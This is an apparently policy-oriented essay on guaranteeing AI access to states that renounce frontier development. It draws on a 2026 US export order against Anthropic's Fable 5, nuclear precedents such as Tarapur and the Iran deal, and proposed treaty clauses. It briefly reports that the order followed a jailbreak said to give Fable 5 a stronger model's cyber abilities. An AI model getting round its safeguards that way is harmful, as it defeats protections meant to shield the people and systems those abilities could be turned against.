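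The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a given export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to citizens of every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

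It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", but BIS has said potential access is not a release. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the order. The legal doubts did little to help customers abroad, because Anthropic complied on the day the letter arrived.

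They could not have predicted this from the government's stated policy either. Early in June the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement ten days later.

### The reason given

Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in his letter. It later emerged that the government was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would have given Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. A researcher at Amazon had found it, and Amazon's chief executive told officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

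In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. On either account, allied governments had done nothing to cause the order. It made no exception for British users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

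### How access came back

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). About 100 organisations benefited (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic described them as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model again, but foreign companies still could not.

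The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to selected partners, as it had before the order.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or if circumstances changed. The second condition is very broad. Foreign users of Fable 5 therefore depend on an understanding between an American company and its government that no other government has signed. The view that such models are dangerous also persists. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the capabilities of the most advanced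 models to nuclear weapons.

The White House got a similar result with OpenAI without issuing an order. It asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected that this should not become "the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Such a request leaves no licence decision to challenge. It also takes nothing away from existing customers, so it may not look like a breach of a promise of access.

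### What the allies did

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," Gillies and Ma (2026) reported in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. But he thought it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not diversify. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was blunter. He said France could not rely on "the goodwill of certain partners" and announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French company Mistral, according to The Edge Singapore.

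The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back.

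These governments could complain about unfairness, but there is no sign that Washington had broken a promise to any of them. They sought something closer to a promise at the G7 summit in France, where leaders weighed a way for "trusted partners" to get America's top models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Little seems to have come of it at the time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that the leaders' meeting with AI executives did not take up the order and ended inconclusively.

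By the start of July the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it already had a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that they joined while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Their cooperation on supply chains did not secure them priority access to American AI.

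*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, as well as Washington, had restricted access to Mythos. The company had limited it since April because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. A renouncing state would need both an access assurance from the American government and a contract with the company, because a private company could still refuse to sell despite the assurance, and the government could still forbid the sale despite the contract.

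### Chip rules under two presidents

Access to chips has changed with the administration. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Canada and France, could have bought advanced chips with few limits, while most other countries, even NATO members such as Poland, would have faced caps. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation".

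The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a November 2026 rule which notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Nobody lost a shipment because of the Diffusion Rule, and its end was good news for countries that faced caps. But the eighteen partners lost a written advantage over everyone else, which they had held for four months and never been able to use.

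The November rule tightened access again by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company that meets certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer in Malaysia who started planning a data centre in January 2025 would have seen caps announced, dropped, and then replaced by a licence requirement in about the time it takes to build a large site.

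The rule also covers chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world may need American authorisation, even for hardware it has already installed, if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Chips in a state's own territory are still safer than an online service, because a change in American rules does not switch them off, but an owner who ignores the rules risks losing future supplies. The American government does at least give a reason connected with the buyers, which is that it considers the five countries unusually likely places for chips to be diverted to China.

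### Would Chinese models be a safer supply?

Some governments already build on Chinese open-weight models. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national AI programme uses them. Once a state has downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back, so its access is more dependable than access to Fable 5 was in June.

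China could still withhold new versions. It has the legal means to restrict exports of AI technology and has used them before. In 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. It is unclear whether Beijing would do the same to its leading language models, but it might want to keep a military advantage or have something to trade for American chips. The companies might also choose to stop releasing open weights. Matthias Hein, a machine-learning researcher at Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, warns against counting on commercial firms to keep releasing them.

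### The fuel for Tarapur

An older nuclear case is closer to the proposed AI bargain because the supplier made a decades-long promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. In return, India agreed to use only American fuel at the station and to accept safeguards there.

In May 1974, while the United States was supplying fuel for an Indian nuclear power station, India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from another reactor, which Canada had supplied and for which the United States had provided heavy water. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities as a condition of receiving American nuclear exports. India refused. President Carter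 nevertheless approved two more fuel shipments in 1980. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by two votes. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead.

The United States argued that the test had changed the basis of the deal because India had used American heavy water, supplied for peaceful purposes, to make an explosive, and that Congress was therefore entitled to set stricter terms for India. India replied that its explosion was peaceful, that no fuel from Tarapur had gone into it, and that one country could not rewrite an international agreement by changing its own law.

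India had reason to object, because it had kept to the terms governing Tarapur and the United States applied a new condition to an existing contract. But the condition was a response to India's nuclear test, and the United States, having unintentionally helped India build the bomb, could hardly be expected to ignore the test. A state that renounced frontier AI and kept its word would have a much stronger claim to continued supply than India had.

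The dispute also shows that one leader's good faith may do little to guarantee a promise. Carter had signed the 1978 act but still wanted to send the fuel, and he only narrowly succeeded. An American president could likewise promise AI in good faith to a state that renounced developing it, and then lose the vote needed to keep that promise.

India avoided the worst outcome partly because it still had something to bargain with. The spent fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium, and India maintained that an American default would free it from the restrictions on extracting that plutonium. Washington therefore had its own reason to find another fuel supplier, and France was willing to take on the role.

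### How much the record proves

| Case | Had the supplier promised to continue? | What prompted the change | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No known promise to foreign governments | A suspected flaw in Fable's safeguards | Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No, though it set out terms for each group of countries | A new president | The caps never took effect |
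| Chip rule of November 2026 | No | Fear of diversion to China | Five more countries need licences |
| Tarapur, 1978–82 | Yes, for thirty years | India's test, then a new American law | France took over the supply |

None of these cases involved breaking a promise made in exchange for renunciation. India never gave up the option of nuclear weapons, and the countries that lost Fable 5 had given up nothing to get it. A formal bargain might make a supplier more careful. Still, the American government was able to stop supply within a day, and its reason in June was unrelated to the conduct of the customers' governments, so good conduct would not have protected them.

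A defender of such bargains could answer that access held up fairly well in June. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, older models stayed on sale throughout, and the order that caused it was the first known of its kind in several years of selling AI abroad. Suppliers also have good reason to keep their customers. Anthropic lost sales and worked every day to get the order lifted, and Lecornu's announcement suggests that the United States lost some influence in France.

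The commercial part of this answer is weaker than it looks because the company that lost the revenue did not make the decision. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to cut them off. That promise is useful, but a lawsuit may take far longer than nineteen days.

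European customers also don't seem to have left in large numbers. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, a researcher at France's national research centre says that most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty. The United States therefore lost little from the episode, and fear of losing customers would do little to discourage another such order. A state that had given up its own frontier programme would find it even harder to leave.

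The quick return of Fable 5 is better evidence, but limited. The commitments Lutnick listed were all Anthropic's, and foreign governments could do little to speed them up. How much nineteen days without access matter depends on the use. An office can fall back on an older model, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and attackers would not have waited for access to return in July.

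## Which treaty terms would make breaking the promise costly?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, allied governments could not accuse Washington of breaking a promise, because there is no sign that any of them had one. A treaty would give them a written promise, but Ukraine had one too, and it did not protect the country. A state has reason to keep a promise only while it would gain no more from breaking it than it would lose in penalties and future cooperation. Treaty drafters can do little about the gain, but they can raise the penalty, make breaches easier to prove, help other states respond together, and order the steps so that a renouncing state still has something to withhold. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used several of these devices, mostly to protect the stronger side.

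### The Iran deal and its collapse

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN, American and European sanctions. China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain also took part. The text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). The main sanctions would end on the same day that the IAEA confirmed Iran had carried out a list of nuclear measures. Some American and European restrictions would last up to eight years, and the Council's would last ten.

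The 2015 Iran nuclear deal guarded against Iranian cheating with a *snapback* clause, which restores a penalty automatically unless a body votes to stop it. Any participating state could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it failed to, the old sanctions returned. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could only veto the resolution continuing the relief, which would help bring the sanctions back.

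On 8 May 2018 the United States announced that it would reimpose its own sanctions on Iran. Iran complied with the nuclear deal at first but later resumed prohibited activities (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is fairly close to weapons grade. France, Germany and Britain called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" and triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Three weeks later only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief. The UN sanctions returned at the end of September, along with a ban on enrichment.

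The powers disagree about who caused the deal to collapse. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* summarises the Council meeting that held the vote. France said there that Iran had chosen to stop complying in 2019, while China argued that the American withdrawal had left Iran "no choice" but to scale back its compliance. The order of events supports China's account of how the collapse began, but it does not show that Iran had to respond by enriching to 60 per cent.

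### A penalty for one side only

Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could penalize only Iran, the restrained state, and the deal had no comparable penalty for a promisor that left. On paper Iran counted as a participating state, so it could have notified the UN Security Council that the United States had stopped meeting its commitments. But the only automatic consequence would have been the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

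Iran's other remedy was to stop performing its own side of the deal. The JCPOA records its warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. Iran used this remedy and later faced both the old sanctions and a bombing campaign. The United States risked much less. In her *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, the American ambassador to the UN, Craft (2020), called the JCPOA a "non-binding political arrangement" that any participant could leave without breaking international law. In the same letter, she claimed that the United States could still trigger snapback against Iran, which other governments disputed.

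Iran is an imperfect comparison for a middle power such as Canada. The UN Security Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme before 2015, and a Canadian decision to resume training models would cause far less alarm than Iranian enrichment. But under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state that resumed training could face "Protective Actions", including military strikes. The draft makes no exception for a state that another party has cheated.

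A treaty on AI could turn snapback around, so that the promisor's default automatically released the renouncing state.

| | Snapback in the Iran deal | A reversed version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any participating state | Any renouncing state |
| On what ground | A state's belief that another has significantly failed to perform | A finding that the promisor has missed a measurable term |
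| What happens by default | Sanctions on Iran return | Limits on the renouncing state lapse |
| Who can stop it | The Council, by a vote open to veto, or the state that complained | The injured state, once supply resumes |
| Who has to act for it to work | Governments everywhere | The renouncing state itself |

The last row matters because Russia and China have obstructed the restored sanctions, which they say never lawfully took effect. In March 2026 the American representative complained that they were blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions, which still had no chair (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). In September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor compliance (enikos.gr, *ΟΗΑ*). Washington then sought a substitute body outside their control (Massoud (2026), *US pushes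 for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Unlike these sanctions, a restored right to train models can be used without a committee.

Snapback has also proved hard to undo. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end a war of more than three months, but the sanctions relief Tehran wanted had to pass through the same divided Council (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path*, 2026). In November the two governments were still in contact about ending the war. A reversed snapback should therefore end automatically when the promisor resumes supply, or a short default could destroy the agreement.

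### Ratification and what it adds

Craft's argument depended on the JCPOA being a political arrangement, so a ratified treaty would have ruled it out. The American promise was also weakly worded. Washington promised to make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and its promise not to reimpose sanctions applied only "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". An access treaty for AI would need a plain duty to supply. It would also need a matching change in American export law, because the commerce secretary used existing legal powers to stop Fable 5.

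Ratification makes a treaty more awkward to leave but doesn't prevent withdrawal. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved thirty years earlier. Whether a president may end such a treaty alone is an unresolved constitutional question, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It argues that presidents who leave and rejoin agreements at will create "profound instability". Congress can also make commitments unstable, as it did when the 1978 act added a condition to India's fuel contract. The Senate may also refuse to ratify a treaty, though a promise to sell AI should be easier to pass than the promise of military defense that Ukraine wanted.

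Some treaties continue to bind states after they leave. Iceland gave notice in March 2026 that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but a sunset clause requires it to keep protecting existing investments for another twenty years (IISD, *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty*, 2026). An AI treaty could likewise require a great power that leaves to keep supplying what it promised for a fixed time. The energy clause has force because investors can bring claims against a state that ignores it, so an AI version would need someone able to bring a claim and a tribunal able to hear it.

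### Triggers and a tribunal

The American letter that lifted the controls on Anthropic's models gives no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. A treaty could replace this discretion with numerical limits, such as a maximum number of days of interrupted service per year, a maximum delay between a model's release at home and abroad, or a price ceiling. These limits would also make gradual default easier to call a breach than if the treaty promised only "access".

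Someone then has to decide whether the promisor has missed a numerical commitment. The JCPOA sent disputes to a commission of the participants and then to foreign ministers. Either side could also request an advisory board, with one member from each side and one independent member, but its opinion was not binding. These steps took about 35 days, and another 30 had to pass before sanctions returned. The loss of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so it would have ended before the ministers finished. An AI treaty would need a panel with binding rulings, and the promisor would have to keep the service running while the panel considered the dispute.

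A promisor could sabotage the panel by refusing to appoint its member, much as Russia and China have kept the sanctions committee without a chair. Commercial arbitration commonly solves this by letting an outside authority fill the empty seat. No procedure can make the promisor obey the ruling, so a ruling is useful mainly because it authorises other states to act.

Severe remedies can also discourage complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) warned soon after the JCPOA that Iran's threat to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned could discourage other parties from acting on some violations. A renouncing state would face a similar choice if its only response to the late delivery of a model were to end the treaty, so it needs milder remedies for minor breaches.

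### Benefits before restraint

Phased exchange helps a state avoid losing its leverage all at once, as Ukraine did when its last warheads left. In a hypothetical example, a state values its option to develop frontier AI at 100 and gives it up in five equal steps, each after the promisor delivers a benefit worth 25. If the promisor defaults after the third step, the state has given up 60 and received 75. If the state had instead given up the whole option after the first benefit and the promisor had then defaulted, the state would have given up 100 for 25.

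In an AI treaty, the state might first declare its large data centres in return for a shipment of chips. It could cap training after a year of reliable access to models, and close its largest sites after several more. Chips suit this arrangement better than access to an online service because the state keeps them if the deal fails, while the promisor can cut off access at any time.

The JCPOA's concessions were balanced when they were exchanged, but the United States could reverse its part more easily than Iran could. Iran agreed to remove the core vessel of its Arak reactor and fill the openings with concrete, whereas the United States could restore its sanctions by executive decision. Iran could respond when sanctions returned only because it had kept its enrichment plants. A state that renounces AI should put its least reversible steps last, and may want to leave some out. Phasing also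 doesn't protect the state in the years after the final step, when the promisor has received everything it wanted and still owes supply.

### A right to start again

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* already lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a "material breach". A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose.

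Larger treaties are harder to end or suspend after a breach. The other parties can do so only if they all agree, so a single friend of the promisor could block them. A state that the breach "specially" affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the promisor. But a promise not to develop frontier AI is probably owed to every party, so suspending it towards one would not clearly permit a training run. Any party may also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". That might apply if the promisor abandoned limits on its own training, but it would be much harder to invoke if the promisor had merely cut off one customer.

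The injured state must normally give notice and wait three months before it responds, and if another party objects, the two have to look for a settlement. It can also lose its right to respond under Article 45 if its conduct suggests that it has accepted the breach. A state that puts up with models arriving late for years, because poor service is better than none, might lose its right this way.

A treaty's own terms on breach override Article 60, so drafters can write a better rule. An AI treaty could give the injured state an express right to resume development after a finding of default, and forbid the other parties to punish it for doing so. This right would not provide the state with chips. Resumed development might also create the dangers the treaty was meant to prevent, though keeping inspectors in place would reduce that risk.

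### Leaving together

A promisor may not care much if one small customer leaves. In the earlier invented example, a promisor that gains 100 by cheating one of its four partners loses 108 if all four stop cooperating, which leaves it 8 worse off. If even one of them stays, it loses only 81 and comes out 19 ahead. It could therefore offer one state a better deal to stay and still profit from cheating another.

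Under a collective exit clause, states would leave by default and would have to act to stay. This removes the awkwardness of leaving first, but a state could still accept the promisor's offer. Coordinated withdrawal is at least possible, since several West African states have together left treaties that establish international organisations (Zuccari 2026, *The African States’ Practice of Withdrawal*).

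The promisor might not believe a threat by its partners to free every party to build frontier AI over a dispute with one supplier. If the treaty exists because frontier AI is dangerous, carrying out that threat would be reckless. A limited joint response, such as withholding exports or contributions to shared projects, is more believable.

### How much warning is enough?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements should end. He assumes a treaty that caps training compute, signed by NATO members and China. He also assumes that some less capable states stay outside it and that no party has the technical means to halt another's development. The great powers' main reason to keep their word would then be to protect their reputations. None of the eight earlier agreements he reviewed set conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved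 its purpose. They deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

| Agreement | Notice required to leave | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after about 14 years in force | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003; many states do not recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
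| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Ozone convention (1985) | 1 year, after 4 years in force | None |
| START (1991) | 6 months | None; later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after 3 years in force | The United States has used it twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, and no exit during a war | None |

Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty's Article X requires three.

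Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. His model is the ozone convention, whose members first committed to research and agreed binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. He would reverse that order by imposing the limits at once and working out how to relax them afterwards.

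Under a fixed term, a renouncing state would give up five years of development instead of an indefinite number, but it would have to negotiate again at the end, possibly from a weaker position. Finke also suggests that agreement among a subset of the parties might be enough to move to the next phase. A renouncing state outside that subset would have no say over how long its restraint lasted.

Any party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke derives the figure from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project to date took about four months, so the parties would have time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If there were no such outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal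 clause.

His reasoning applies to a party that needs to leave quickly. A renouncing state needs a long notice period when its promisor leaves, because that period is its only warning. If it has kept its chips and staff and can restart in two months, four months' notice is enough. If it needs two years to rebuild, it will spend twenty months without either the promisor's AI or its own. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the leaders would gain about 23 points in that time.

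The *If Anyone Builds It* companion draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Its Article XV also requires a departing state to help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. The aim of stopping states from using withdrawal as a route to superintelligence is reasonable. But the condition would be disastrous for a state that withdrew because its supplier had broken a promise, since that state would have neither the promised supply nor the means to replace it.

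A treaty needs separate notice periods for the limits on a promisor's own training and for its duty to supply. It could let the promisor lift the limits after four months, as Finke proposes, while a sunset clause kept the duty to supply in force for two years.

### A model clause set

These clauses combine the devices. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Supply.** The promisor shall let each renouncing state buy every general-purpose model on sale in the promisor's own market, within 60 days of release and at no higher price.
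2. **Stages.** A renouncing state shall take each step of restraint only after inspectors confirm that it has received the benefit due for that step.
3. **Default.** The promisor defaults if it interrupts supply for more than 14 days in a year or otherwise breaks clause 1, whatever its reason.
4. **Panel.** Three arbitrators shall give a binding ruling within 30 days of a complaint. Each side names one, and the president of the International Court of Justice names the third and fills any seat still empty after ten days. Supply continues meanwhile.
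5. **Reversed snapback.** Fifteen days after a finding of default, the training ceiling of every renouncing state rises tenfold. After 180 days it lapses. It returns when supply does.
6. **Joint response.** While the default lasts, renouncing states shall withhold from the promisor the chip-making equipment, components and project contributions listed in an annex.
7. **Protection.** No party shall use sanctions or force against training that clause 5 permits. Inspections continue.
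8. **Exit.** The promisor may end the limits on its own training on four months' notice, but clause 1 binds it for 24 months from that notice.

Suppose a promisor with four partners cuts off service to one of them, cites national security, names no arbitrator and ignores everything that follows. It cannot prevent a ruling, because the court's president appoints the missing arbitrator and clause 3 allows no excuse. The panel finds a default within 30 days of the complaint. The promisor still does not restore the service, so the injured state's hospitals must rely on whatever other systems they can run.

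Fifteen days later, all four partners may train larger models. The promisor has no vote on this, an improvement on both the Budapest Memorandum and the Iran deal. But the right is of little use to a partner that has surrendered its chips and buys new ones from the promisor's companies, unless it has access to compute that the promisor cannot switch off. The promisor could also threaten tariffs or an attack on the new training sites. Clause 7 forbids both, but a government that ignores clause 1 can also ignore clause 7, just as Russia ignored the UN Charter.

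That leaves the joint response, whose force depends on who the partners are. The Netherlands and Japan have chip supply companies that the promisor could not quickly replace. If they were among the four and carried out clause 6, they could slow the promisor's own AI programme. Four countries that only import chips would have almost nothing to list in the annex.

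## Which physical and technical arrangements would hold the promise in place?

A renouncing state that wins a ruling against its promisor still needs models and chips, and a promisor that has broken the treaty is unlikely to deliver them. Some arrangements are meant to solve this by placing the goods out of the promisor's reach before a dispute starts, or by building limits into the hardware the promisor uses. A reserve of nuclear fuel has worked in the first way since 2019. The versions designed for AI are still proposals.

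### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, as a last resort for member states whose fuel supply fails. According to the IAEA, this is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that governments and other donors gave $150 million, enough for about twenty years of operation.

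The IAEA owns the uranium. Kazakhstan guards it and leases the building to the agency for one euro a year, and the plant's staff may enter without the agency's permission only in an emergency. Rauf (2015), who described the plans before the bank opened, lists the conditions for releasing uranium. A power station must have lost its supply, and its government must have failed to find fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means. The government must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, comply with it, and pay the full cost of replacing the uranium it takes.

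Countries that sell nuclear material often attach conditions that bind later owners, such as a right to approve transfers to other states. Some suppliers wanted the agency to respect these rights when it released fuel from the bank. The agency's secretariat objected because a reserve that needs suppliers' consent offers little protection when a supplier refuses to sell. It said it would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. On those terms, a supplier has no say over the fuel after selling it to the agency. The agency's model agreement with recipients is slightly less clear, since it still refers to the agency's obligations to the uranium's country of origin.

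A hostile government might find other ways to obstruct a release. A state cannot buy from the bank while the IAEA's Board of Governors is considering a problem with its safeguards, and the board is made up of governments, so a supplier with enough allies could perhaps keep a complaint open. Shipments must also cross other countries, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The railway to the port of St Petersburg is several thousand kilometres long, and the agency relies on a 2015 promise by Russia's state nuclear corporation not to interfere with shipments. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports a similar transit agreement with China in 2017.

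A state can use the bank without renouncing anything. The IAEA says the bank does not affect members' right to build their own fuel plants. India could not have used it during the Tarapur dispute, however, because it refused safeguards on all its facilities. The bank is also small. Rauf notes that it holds three reactor reloads, while the market supplies more than 380 a year. The bank could help one customer through a political dispute but could not replace a major supplier.

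### What would an AI reserve hold?

A stored AI model is soon overtaken by newer ones, unlike low-enriched uranium, which does not deteriorate. An AI reserve would therefore need to be a standby data centre that receives a copy of each new model on its release and has the chips, electricity and engineers to run it.

Unlike reactor fuel, a model is not used up when someone runs it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that people can copy software at almost no cost, and that one country's use of a model does not prevent another's. A single deposited model could therefore serve every renouncing state in an emergency, as long as the reserve had enough chips to run it.

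If the promisor stopped making deposits, the members would keep the last model they had received. A state that needed two years to rebuild its own programme could start that period with a model from the reserve that was level with the frontier. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, that model would be 28 points behind by the end. That is far better than having no model, and the state would know in advance how quickly its position would decline.

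The promisor would have to give up any legal say over the deposit, as the IAEA secretariat wanted uranium suppliers to do, but it would have more reason to refuse than they did. The fuel bank's uranium is relatively safe because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it much further, whereas the file that makes a frontier AI model useful also makes it dangerous. The promisor might therefore agree to deposit only models whose loss it could accept, probably older ones.

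### Putting the promisor's chips in escrow

A promisor could also put something of its own at risk. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow of AI chips, in which the promisor would install a large number of its chips in a country over which it has little control. The promisor's engineers would use the chips remotely to train and run models, as they do with other distant data centres. If the promisor broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

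Patell and Guest designed the escrow to reassure America's rivals, but a renouncing state could ask for the same kind of deposit to back a promise of security or supply. That deposit would face the three difficulties they identify.

It is difficult to decide when the promisor should get its property back. If the deposit were money, the promisor could wait for repayment and break its promise the next day. Chips help because the promisor can use them while they remain in escrow, so the host never has to return them. Patell and Guest also consider returning the deposit a fixed time after the promisor's AI reaches an agreed level. Rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up, but a state that has renounced frontier AI would need the deposit to be permanent.

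The parties also have to agree on the size of the deposit. A very large one may be politically impossible for the promisor, but a small one would not deter it from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, so that the deposit still matters to a promisor that has become much richer.

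Chips also lose value over time. In the earlier invented case, the promisor would keep its promise after a power shift only if it faced a penalty of at least 73 for breaking it. If it deposits chips worth 100 and they lose a third of their value each year, they will be worth 67 after one year, which is too little. The promisor would have to keep replacing them, but a missed replacement would at least give the other side an early warning.

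Finally, a powerful promisor might recapture the chips by force. Patell and Guest partially answer this concern by suggesting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it detected an attack. The promisor would then have to strike its victim and the escrow site at the same time. The risk of recapture matters less for a promise of access, because a government that delivers models late is unlikely to invade the host country over the penalty.

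The penalty would work differently depending on which country hosted the chips. If the renouncing state held them, it could seize them as compensation and use them to run whatever models it had. The promisor would worry about a false accusation, so it would probably insist on a tribunal's ruling before any seizure. A neutral country would be less likely to invent a breach, but less willing to confront a great power on another state's behalf. In either case, the treaty could let the host seize the chips in small batches, so that the promisor would not lose all of them over a minor default.

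### Weapons with built-in restraint

Patell and Guest describe two more speculative devices that concern attack rather than supply. An *active shield* is a weapon designed so that it cannot be used for a first strike. It would need sensors and software that let it fire only after an enemy had attacked, and neither side could be allowed a way to fool the sensors. Other states would have to verify that the shields worked, that they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, and that the owner was not secretly building unrestricted weapons.

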